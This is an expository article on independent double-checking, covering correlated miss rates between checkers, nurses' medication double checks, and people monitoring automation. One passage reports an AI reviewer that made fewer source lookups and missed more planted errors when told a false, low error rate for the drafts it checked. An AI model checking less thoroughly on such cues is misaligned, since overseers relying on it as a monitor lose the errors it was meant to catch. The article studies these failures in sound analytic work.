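# Independent double-checking when one of the checkers is an AI

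## What a second check can add

Double-checking means having two checkers examine the same work, so that the second can catch errors the first misses. For example, two nurses compare a syringe with the prescription, two radiologists read the same mammogram, or one engineer reads a program another wrote. AI systems now also read scans, review code and grade other AI systems' answers, so the checkers may be two people, a person and an AI, or two AIs. The second checker adds less the more of the first checker's misses it repeats.

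The usual argument for a second checker is based on multiplying the two checkers' miss rates. Suppose each checker misses 20% of errors and their misses are statistically independent, so knowing that one missed an error tells you nothing about whether the other will. Then the second checker misses 20% of the 20% that got past the first, and only 4% of errors are joint misses, meaning that they escape both checkers.

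The multiplication goes wrong as soon as the misses tend to coincide. In a review of the mathematics of redundant software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the chance that two programs fail together as the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the two failures go together. The same equation holds for any two checkers. Written with the correlation coefficient ρ (0 for independent misses, 1 for identical ones), it becomes

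joint miss = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. With both at 20% the square root comes to 0.16, so ρ = 0.5 gives 4% + 8% = 12%, and ρ = 1 gives 20%, exactly what one checker would have missed alone. The figure of 12% is worse than it looks. At that correlation, a checker who catches 80% of all errors catches only 40% of the errors that got past the first checker, and those are the only ones for which anybody needed a second check.

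When misses are rare, even a weak correlation between two checkers' errors greatly increases the share of cases that both miss. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on comparing the errors of clinicians and language models, describes an illustrative audit in which the clinician errs on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err on 0.71% of cases. In the example, both err on 1.5%, about twice as many, with a correlation of only about 0.1.

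The word "independent" causes much confusion. In hospitals and engineering firms, an independent check usually means a check by someone who does not know the first checker's answer. This procedure does not guarantee that the two checkers' errors are statistically independent. Littlewood and colleagues complain of the "profligate" way writers on the subject confuse these two kinds of independence.

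### Why checkers who never talk still fail together

The explanation dates from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report on a scheme in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs settles each output. Their model gives every input x a number θ(x), which later writers call its difficulty: the proportion of all the programmers who might have had the job whose program would fail on x. Draw two programmers at random and keep them apart. On any one input their programs fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows beforehand which input will turn up, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, and

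average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the product rule. The second is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies, even programs written by people who never communicated will, on average, fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

The same reasoning applies to checkers. Suppose 90% of cases are easy, and any checker misses the error in 5% of them, while 10% are hard, and any checker misses the error in 80% of them. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. The product rule gives a joint miss rate of 12.5% × 12.5%, or 1.6%. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.8², or 6.6%, about four times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the hard cases. It is higher because a miss by the first checker raises the chance that the case is hard from 10% to 64%, which raises the chance that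 the second checker also misses the error from 12.5% to 53%.

How much a second check adds depends more on how widely difficulty varies between cases than on the average difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate a small variation with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is picked at random, both land tails 26% of the time, a difference few people would care about from the 25% that independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues give an example at the other extreme. Their imaginary program always works on one input that makes up 99% of the demand, but often fails on a few of the others, and its overall failure rate is 0.58%. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs gives a joint failure rate of about 0.003%, but the correct figure is 0.37%, roughly a hundred times higher. Adding the second program therefore removes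 about a third of the failures, rather than nearly all of them. This is a problem for anyone pairing two very reliable checkers, because the cases they still miss are likely to be the hard ones.

Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect, for the same reason. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, the average program fails twice in ten thousand runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because they assume that some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs. On inputs where more than half the population fails, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This is one reason a panel may have far fewer effective votes (the number of fully independent judges who would provide as much information) than members.

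These results are averages over a population of possible checkers, so a particular pair may do better or worse. For a new task nobody knows θ, because estimating it would take many separate attempts at the same cases. But experiments have supported the prediction that separate attempts tend to fail on the same cases. Knight and Leveson (1986) found this in programs written by people, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated their study, found it in programs written by AI coding agents.

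### Checkers with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee's two programmers come from one population and so find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. If the two checkers use different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, and the extra term in the probability that both fail becomes the covariance between the two functions. This covariance is negative when one checker's hard cases tend to be the other's easy ones, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

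If the tenth of cases that are hard for the second checker in the worked example did not overlap with the tenth that are hard for the first, each checker would still miss 12.5% of errors. But 80% of cases would be easy for both and 20% would be hard for exactly one, so both would miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 1.0% of errors. That is lower than the 1.6% given by the product rule and the 6.6% for two checkers with the same weak spots.

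*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the mathematics directly to people who look for faults. It reuses data from an experiment in which students examined two simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each program, so they could count how many each student found. Twenty-seven students read the code and thirty-six tested the program's behaviour. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the readers missed another.

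| Share of faults left after two checks | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair does better in both programs, and in the second it does better than independence would predict. These figures come from combining the groups' miss rates fault by fault, not from actual pairs, and they assume that two people looking for the same fault do not influence each other. The set of faults is also small. The same two methods gave a negative covariance on one program and a slightly positive one on the other, which is a good reason not to assume the sign in advance. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They add that a partner who errs differently but much more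 often can be a worse choice than a second copy of the better method.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the idea to a person working with a computer. Its example is software that marks suspicious features on mammograms for a human reader, using numbers that are hypothetical but realistic in size. Together, reader and software miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, lowers this to 18.7%, because readers seldom need help with those cases. The same cut on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%. A designer who tunes the software for average performance may therefore be focusing on the cases where readers need the least help.

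Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 language models by how well a program could compress pairs of their answers together, a rough measure of how similarly two models compose text. On all ten families of unrelated test questions, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. The association was modest, averaging −0.216 on a scale where −1 would be perfect. Two different models can also both miss an entire type of error. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models looked for 145 known errors in manuscripts. With text alone, one caught 36% of the contradictions between numbers and the other caught 1%. Neither caught any of the errors that reversed a trend, so the second reviewer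 added nothing on those.

### Doing the work again, or looking it over

A second checker can either do the task again, so that someone can compare the two answers (replication), or inspect the first answer for errors (review).

When two checkers are both wrong but give different answers, comparing them still exposes the problem. The joint-miss formula leaves out this advantage of replication. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) uses it in a system for transcribing historical documents. Two models label each field separately, the system accepts the label if they match, and a human jury settles the rest, so an error goes unnoticed only when both models give the same wrong label. Two models that err independently will rarely produce the same wrong string in a free-text field, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the advantage disappears. The size of the advantage also depends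 on whether someone is there to resolve the mismatch. Eckhardt and Lee counted two different wrong outputs as a failure because they had critical software such as flight control in mind and assumed that no higher authority could make up for the loss.

Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, found that "double checking" of medicines in hospitals refers to three different mental tasks. The first is comparing two pieces of information, such as a label and a prescription. They count only this as a check, and define a double check as the same comparison done twice, whether by one person, two people or a barcode scanner. The second task is working out a value from scratch, such as by calculating a dose or counting pills. The third is judging plausibility, as when a nurse reads a prescription and realises, from professional knowledge, that the drug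 needs a different carrier solution.

Independence means something different for replication, comparison and plausibility review. Replication can be independent in the full procedural sense, because a second person can generate a value without knowing the first result, write it down, and only then compare the two. Comparison cannot, because the checker has to read both pieces of information, and reading the first shapes what they expect to see in the second. A designer can only weaken this effect, for example by having people read the digits of an infusion rate from right to left. For plausibility review, Pfeiffer and colleagues think independence is unimportant and would rather give reviewers quiet and freedom from interruption, so that they can use their own knowledge. That seems right as advice about procedure, but it does not solve the problem Eckhardt and Lee describe, since two reviewers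 with the same gap in their training will find the same wrong dose plausible even if nobody interrupts them.

The distinction between the three tasks also matters for AI checkers, because an instruction to "double-check this" doesn't specify which one the model should perform. The AI might replicate the work by recomputing a total from the source figures, or it might only judge plausibility by reading the finished report, where it can already see the answer, and deciding whether it seems sensible.

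### What knowing about the other checker does

Even when two checkers know nothing about each other, their errors are dependent because some cases are hard for both. Shared surroundings add to this dependence because, as Pfeiffer and colleagues point out, noise on the ward or a confusing drug label can mislead both nurses at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail. Four other sources of dependence arise because one checker knows something about the other.

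Priming is the effect of having heard or seen something about the first answer before making one's own examination. A nurse who hears "this should be 5 millilitres" and then looks at the syringe is inclined to see 5. A check that follows such a hint is a primed check. (Pfeiffer and colleagues would drop that term and have researchers describe instead what a given procedure does to limit the bias. The distinction is still handy for telling a check with a hint from a check without one.)

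Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own examination. It can also occur when the machine flags nothing, as when software marks nothing on a scan and the reader stops looking. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians classified disorders of the larynx first unaided and then with an AI model's classification in view. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. In 102 assessments the clinician had been right and the model wrong, and in 24 of these (23.5%) the clinician switched to the model's answer, so that both were wrong. The clinicians were also not very good at telling when to defer to the model. Where they had initially disagreed with it, they adopted its answer 39% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was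 wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort when you know that someone else shares the task. A blind procedure, in which checkers cannot see each other's answers, does not prevent it, because a checker may still slacken knowing that someone else will check too. Social deference is agreeing with another checker, or keeping quiet, because of that checker's status, confidence or apparent reliability. For example, a junior nurse may spot a mistake but not dare to raise it with a senior doctor, which protects the patient no better than missing it.

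AI checkers, like people, can defer to a first checker that seems reliable, and a false belief about its reliability can cancel much of the second check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts about companies' accounts and could look up one line of a financial statement at a time. The drafts had an error rate of 30%, but when the reviewer was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than it otherwise did. Warning it to treat claims about track records as unverified made almost no difference to the number of lookups, and the share of errors it missed was still 17.5 percentage points higher. The errors were easy to find once the reviewer looked, since nine lookups were enough to find every planted error.

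### When the two disagree

So far, an error has counted as caught if either checker objects. That rule catches the most errors, but it also lets either checker raise a false alarm. Suppose each checker misses 20% of errors, as before, and also objects to 10% of correct cases. The table shows the results for two checkers under two simple rules, with independent judgements and with a correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of mistake.

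| Rule | Errors missed, ρ = 0 | Errors missed, ρ = 0.5 | Sound cases flagged, ρ = 0 | Sound cases flagged, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker only | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Flag if either objects | 4% | 12% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Flag only if both object | 36% | 28% | 1% | 5.5% |

When errors are rare, a second check can add many more false alarms than caught errors. Among 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain an error, adding a second independent checker catches 16 more errors and raises 891 more false alarms if either checker's objection is enough to flag a case. Requiring both to object nearly eliminates the false alarms, but the pair then misses more errors than either checker would alone.

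For this reason, double-checking usually needs arbitration, a step that decides between two checkers who disagree. Always siding with the first checker makes the second useless, while accepting every objection brings back all the false alarms. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends sending each disagreement between a clinician and a model to an independent second clinician, arguing that deferring to either party would gradually reduce the independence that made the pair useful. The jury in *Double Triangle Annotation* sensibly goes back to the original image, but it sees both models' answers beside the image, so its check is primed by them.

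Even a good arbiter reviews only disagreements, so it misses errors that the checkers share. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) measured these missed errors when AI models replicate each other's work. Its method compares a model's answer with one or two others, either from the same model under a different prompt or from a model of another family. It acts on the answer only if all of them agree and passes everything else on. Across 6,000 questions and eight models, the method settled 70% of items without help, but it let through 16% of the first model's errors because the other answers repeated them. The weakest design tested took its second answer from the same model under the same prompt, with only some added randomness.

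## Two nurses checking one dose

Hospitals have the longest experience with independent checking by people. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. Johanna Westbrook's research group at Macquarie University in Australia has produced much of the best evidence on whether double-checking works.

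Usually, one nurse prepares a dose and a second compares it with the prescription before the patient gets it. Most policies build the comparison around the "five rights": the right patient, medicine, dose, route and time. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American body that collects reports of medication errors, sets out the independent version in *Independent Double Checks* (2019). In this version, neither checker knows the other's result. For a chemotherapy dose, a pharmacist recalculates the amount and prepares the syringe. A nurse then recalculates the amount from the order and compares the answer with the syringe.

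Many hospitals require double checks to be independent without explaining how to do them or why independence matters. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, obtained usable policies from 82 English hospital trusts through freedom of information requests. All 82 required a double check for at least some controlled drugs (drugs, such as opioids, that the law restricts because people may misuse them), and 78% required one for medicines given to children. The check had to be independent in 63% of the policies, but only 26% gave any detail on either point.

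### What nurses do on the wards

In 2016, trained observers sent by Westbrook's group watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital's policy was unusually explicit. It prohibited nurses from giving each other details of the medicine before or during the check, and it included a flow chart of who does what. The observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked the dose then compared it with the patient's chart. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, other than in timing, counted as an error.

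The policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these (1.0%) independently. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, in which the first nurse gave the second some hint, and the remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. An auditor who asked only whether two nurses had checked would have reported compliance above 90%. A single remark about one step was enough for a check to count as primed, so the primed group includes both checks with one slip and checks that the nurses did together from start to finish.

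Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100 and the others had 71. After adjustment for features of the patients, nurses and wards, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a value below 1 means lower odds of an error with a double check. The checks may still have had an effect, because the interval includes both a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error and a moderate increase. The comparison group had only 231 doses.

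The results were different for the 1,577 doses where a double check was optional. Nurses chose to do one for 416 of them, and these had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the rest (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). The difference came mainly from errors in the dose itself. Only seven of the optional checks were independent, so independence does not explain the difference. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check they have asked for. But they were also more likely to ask for one when they were not multitasking, and an unhurried nurse may make fewer errors anyway. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but this cannot remove every difference between the doses nurses chose to have checked and the rest.

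The study cannot show how much independence helps. The researchers had so few independent checks that they analysed them together with the primed ones. Even a separate analysis would have been imprecise, since an error rate of about 72% measured on 36 doses has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. Nobody assigned those 36 checks at random, either. If nurses worked independently when the ward was quiet or when a dose worried them, those circumstances would also affect the error rate.

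The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. The researchers estimated that this took about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

### Why the procedure slips

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip the procedure. The most common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Nurses also skipped checks on familiar drugs and patients, and they checked more when they had less confidence in a colleague. Some junior nurses did not like to ask a senior one, for fear of being a nuisance or seeming to question the senior nurse's expertise.

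In a British children's hospital, observers found that nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Nurses followed the procedure least often on this step, even though it is the easiest to check independently, because a second nurse can do the calculation without seeing the first answer.

Many nurses do not see independence as the point of the check. ISMP cites a 2016 survey in which only a quarter of practitioners considered it essential, while three-quarters preferred to do the check together. When Halligan and colleagues surveyed 48 medication safety officers at English hospitals, only 4% said checking always followed their hospital's policy, and the most common answer was "some of the time". One officer wrote that staff do carry out the second check, but the first person tends to ask "can you check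 this morphine?" rather than "what is this?"

Attempts to improve compliance have mostly measured whether a second check took place. Zhao and colleagues found four such attempts. An American rehabilitation unit gave nurses stickers for the second nurse to sign, and documented double checks of insulin rose from 35% to 72%. The signatures do not show what the second nurse knew before checking. In a Malaysian neonatal unit, the share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5% after retraining and a new standard procedure. The main reasons were that no second nurse was free or that nurses did not want to interrupt a busy colleague. The most convincing success came from an American children's hospital, where staff added two-person verification of infusion pumps to the pause they already took before a procedure. Verification rose from zero to 90% and caught four programming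 errors before they reached a patient.

### A randomised trial of independent checks

In March 2026 Westbrook's group published the first randomised comparison of single-checking and double-checking in which nurses had to double-check independently. It took place in simulated wards, where the researchers could plant errors and count how many the nurses caught. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs in 41 two-hour sessions. Each pair used both methods, and the researchers randomised the order of the methods and the sets of medicines. The nurses handled 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to catch a planted error. They caught the error 72.2% of the time.

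The last column of the table is this report's own calculation of the share of errors two nurses would catch if each did as well as a nurse checking alone and their misses were statistically independent.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) | Product-rule prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01–1.21) | 88.6% |
| Under 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86–1.11) | 92.7% |
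| 5 years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) | 86.5% |

Across all nurses, a single check missed 33.7% of errors. If two nurses' misses were independent, both would miss 0.337 × 0.337 = 11.4% of errors, so the pair would catch 88.6%, which is 22.3 percentage points more than one nurse. The actual gain was 11.4 points, about half that. If the first nurse in a pair caught as much as a nurse working alone, the second caught only about a third of the remaining errors, compared with the two-thirds of all errors that a nurse caught alone. With the trial's figures, the joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.5 between the two nurses' misses.

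The calculation assumes that both nurses work as hard in a pair as they do alone, that the pair acts on an error if either nurse notices it, and that the two sets of medicines were equally hard. It also uses unadjusted percentages. The researchers' adjusted ratio of 1.11 implies a smaller gain, from 66.3% to about 73.6%. That is about a third of the gain under the product rule, so "about half" is probably a high estimate.

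The first assumption is the shakiest, and the researchers tested it by comparing how well nurses did when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. A first checker knows that somebody else will check too but has not yet seen or heard their answer, so priming cannot explain a difference. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as first checkers, which the researchers interpret as social loafing. Taken at face value, that figure means they detected about 58% of errors as first checkers. The second check raised the total to 67%, still below the 73% they detected alone.

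Shared difficulty alone cannot make a pair catch fewer errors than one nurse. If both nurses checked as well as they do alone, the pair would still catch as many errors as one nurse, even if both missed exactly the same ones. A pair can do worse only if at least one nurse checks less well than when working alone, or if a nurse notices an error and the pair fails to act on it. The drop from 73.0% to 67.0% may be chance, since the adjusted ratio is very close to 1. But a drop would also be expected if the procedure kept the nurses' answers separate without keeping up their effort.

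Westbrook's article states the loafing result more starkly, saying that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". This makes sense if it refers to the individual nurse in the first checker's role, which is how the trial defined loafing. The wording could also mean that pairs caught fewer errors, but that would contradict the trial's main result.

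Experienced nurses got 19.3 of a possible 23.3 points of benefit from checking in pairs. They were also the weaker group when checking alone. The trial's headline figures do not show why experience mattered so much. Experienced nurses may be less inclined to rely on a partner, or readier to speak up when they disagree with one.

Independent double-checking also added about five minutes to each set of medicines (4.96, interval 2.10 to 7.83), and most of the nurses told the researchers that it was not feasible on a busy ward. The trial therefore shows what independent checking can do when somebody enforces it, errors are common, and nurses know that researchers are watching. On a real ward, where nurses may do many checks without finding anything, they could well be less attentive.

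### The dispute over the earlier evidence

Before this trial, hospitals had little good evidence on double-checking. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), by Koyama, Westbrook and colleagues, reviewed the literature up to October 2018. It found 13 quantitative studies and rated three of them as good. One recorded only how often nurses followed the procedure. Another, from Finland, found substantially fewer errors among double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.44), but it was observational. The third was a simulation. No study had measured harm, and the reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

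In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomised 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient a drug that required either a single or a double check. They planted two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose. All of the double-check group caught the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check group, but only 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9%. A second nurse evidently helps much more with some errors than with others.

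These differences are larger than two independent nurses should produce. If one nurse catches 9% of dose errors, two independent nurses should catch about 17%, but the pairs caught 33%. For the vial error, one nurse caught 54%, so two should catch about 79%, but the pairs caught 100%. Part of the excess may be chance, since the confidence intervals are very wide (0.90 to 27.74 for the odds ratio on the dose error). Another likely reason is a flaw noted by Koyama and colleagues. The double-check group gave insulin while the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. The simulation also offers a little direct evidence for independence, because independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones did. But that comparison was not randomised, since the nurses themselves determined which kind of check they did. Social deference also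 did harm in some pairs, where the second nurse talked the first out of a justified worry.

ISMP responded to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019). ISMP accepted that most of the studies were poor, but argued that all seven that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double-checking. It also objected that most of the studies covered every kind of medicine, whereas ISMP recommends double checks only for selected high-risk drugs and tasks.

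The second objection is fair. The count of seven is less persuasive, because it includes some very weak studies. One compared two seven-month periods and found four reported errors with double-checking and five without. Another, on insulin, counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports in the double-check group but from medical records in the single-check group. Nurses under-report errors, so this method favours double-checking whether or not it works. In a third, nine of ten observed errors reached the patient where staff double-checked, compared with 16 of 23 where they single-checked. Those figures aren't error rates per dose, but they don't support double-checking.

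ISMP's strongest claim is that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, so that a 10% error rate would fall to 0.5%. Both 95% figures in its list of supporting studies come from pharmacy work. One study tracked dispensing errors, and the other planted errors in medication carts and sample orders. Figures from closer to the patient vary widely: 58% for a second person's check in anaesthesia, and, in Douglass and colleagues' simulation, 100% for the wrong vial but only 33% for the wrong dose. Pharmacy staff routinely compare a finished product with a written order, whereas a ward nurse may have to leave another patient to do it. Pharmacy detection rates are therefore a poor guide to bedside checks. The 2026 trial's 77.7%, for two nurses together, is a much better estimate of what a hospital might get there.

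According to ISMP, a second person can catch errors that start inside one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, because they will rarely make the same slip. Checking independently does little against common-mode failures, which have a cause in the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. ISMP therefore tells hospitals to use barcode scanning to confirm the drug, dose and patient, and to save independent double checks for problems like a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mix-up between lines. It advises against using double checks for every high-alert drug or every child.

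### Telling the checker what to look at

One of the studies on ISMP's list tested the instructions given to the second checker. Ten chemotherapy nurses each checked 14 infusion pumps in a simulated clinic, half with an old checklist and half with a redesigned one. The old checklist had a general instruction about the patient's armband at the top of the form. The new one had a specific step for comparing the name and record number on the armband with the drug label. The nurses caught 3 of 20 wrong-patient errors with the old checklist and 16 of 20 with the new one. Few interventions in this literature have had as large an effect as this more specific instruction.

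The new checklist also gave nurses a vaguer instruction, to stop and ask whether the order made sense given everything they knew. This didn't help. The researchers had planted clinically wrong orders, and the nurses caught none of them with either checklist. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these cases had maximum difficulty for this group, and adding another nurse from the same clinic would probably not have helped. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff who had to give an opioid safely performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check. The item they checked most often was the dose, which 48% checked.

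The redesigned chemotherapy checklist was also meant to make the check more independent. Nurses using the old one tended to glance at the order before reading the pump, so they knew what number to expect. The new one put the pump's settings first, in the same sequence as on its screen. Yet nurses caught pump errors about equally often with both checklists. The researchers believed they had only moved the bias, because a nurse who had just copied a wrong setting from the pump now expected to see that number on the order. This fits Pfeiffer and colleagues' argument that a comparison cannot be fully independent, whichever side the checker reads first.

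### Whether to keep the second nurse

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring routine double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Besides the group's own studies, the article cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped its mandatory double check for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and almost 38,000 doses, reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. That is reassuring about large harms, but the error count came from incident reports, which miss most errors, and the unit may have changed other things at the same time.

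ISMP and Westbrook disagree more about the evidence than about practice. Both think that hospitals double-check too much, and both would keep the second nurse's check for some doses. ISMP wants each hospital to choose those doses in advance by analysing its risks, while Westbrook would leave more of the choice to the nurse at the bedside. The Sydney observations give some support to relying on the nurse's judgement, since optional checks were associated with fewer errors. But nurses tend to skip checks when they know the drug well or trust a colleague, and the dose can still be wrong in either case.

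A planned study in England should help to settle whether hospitals can safely do without routine double-checks. Researchers plan to reduce these checks in six clinical services at three hospital trusts between September 2026 and April 2028, according to the public trial registry entry *Safe administration of medicines intervention* (ISRCTN, 2026). Observers will record medication errors before and after the change. This non-randomised feasibility study is meant to prepare for a full randomised trial.

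## People checking a machine, in pairs and in sequence

In control rooms, cockpits and factories, a machine often does the work or the first inspection, and people try to catch its failures. Safety experts commonly recommend using two people, for the same reason that hospitals have two nurses check a dose. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have tested whether the second person helps. In several of their experiments, participants had to click to see a reading or move a small window over an image to see each part of it. The researchers could therefore measure how much each person looked at as well as what they caught.

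### Two people watching one machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people, nearly all students, three jobs to do at once in a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and monitored an automated system that ran the reaction chambers. The system displayed its diagnosis of one chamber at a time, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two instrument readings. Anyone who did nothing for five seconds lost the chance to check that diagnosis.

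Some participants worked alone. The others each met a partner, who then sat behind a partition. They learned that they shared responsibility for the monitoring and that only the team's result would count. Over 48 minutes, people working alone fully checked an average of 112.3 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 84.6, a quarter fewer. The gap widened as the session went on. Together, the two partners checked an average of 125.0 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone (p = 0.18).

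A study this small could easily miss a real gain, and the pairs did cover about nine percentage points more of the diagnoses. But if two people had each checked as much as a person working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. If they had chosen independently but checked at the lower rate of people with partners, they would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the pairs did. So the partners were not especially prone to skip the same diagnoses. The pairs lost much of the expected benefit because each person checked less, which is a different problem from the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

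Because the machine never failed, this experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they detected failures. In two earlier Berlin experiments that did include failures, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and Manzey and colleagues in 2013, people who believed they had a partner checked less and were more likely to miss a failure.

Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan, who assumed that each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. On that assumption, two or three people would do better than one, but a large enough crew would do worse than a single operator.

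### Telling people that their own checks count

People tend to loaf more when nobody can identify their individual contribution, so one remedy is to tell them that their individual work will be tracked. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) told some participants with partners that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and report back afterwards, and this reduced the loafing.

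In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) tested the remedy again in two experiments. Participants who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs of them did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs of them did better than one person.

When failures are fairly easy to find, a 25% drop in each person's detection rate can cancel the whole benefit of adding a partner. Suppose one person alone finds eight failures in nine. After the drop, each partner finds six in nine, and if their misses are independent, the pair together finds eight in nine. If a person alone finds fewer than eight in nine, the pair should still find more than that person would, unless the partners also tend to miss the same failures.

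The participants changed their behaviour because they expected feedback, which they would get only after the experiment. It is unclear how long the effect would last in a job where the feedback never had any consequences. The experimenters also told the comparison group that only the team's result mattered, which few employers would say. Individual feedback may therefore have less effect where people already feel answerable for their own work.

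Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But in a later analysis of the same flights, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may not have made them more careful, since conscientious pilots may be inclined both to feel accountable and to double-check. It is not obvious how an employer could make operators feel accountable. The pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there, so an operator's own account of a check is poor evidence that it took place.

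### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments on two kinds of error. An omission error is missing an event because the machine did not announce it, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the machine. In the first experiment, 80 students did a simplified flying task, half of them with a computer that announced events. The computer failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who never had its help. The students with the computer did better than the others on events that it announced correctly.

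Another 144 students then did the task, 48 alone and 96 in two-person crews. All of them knew that the instruments were always right and that the computer was sometimes wrong. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

This result is hard to interpret because only one crew member could press the buttons. The other helped to monitor while working through 75 multiplication problems, and could only act on what they noticed by speaking up. Social loafing, distraction or reluctance to interrupt could have cancelled the benefit of a second person, and Skitka did not record where anyone was looking. A parallel study with professional pilots also found these errors in two-person crews, but did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

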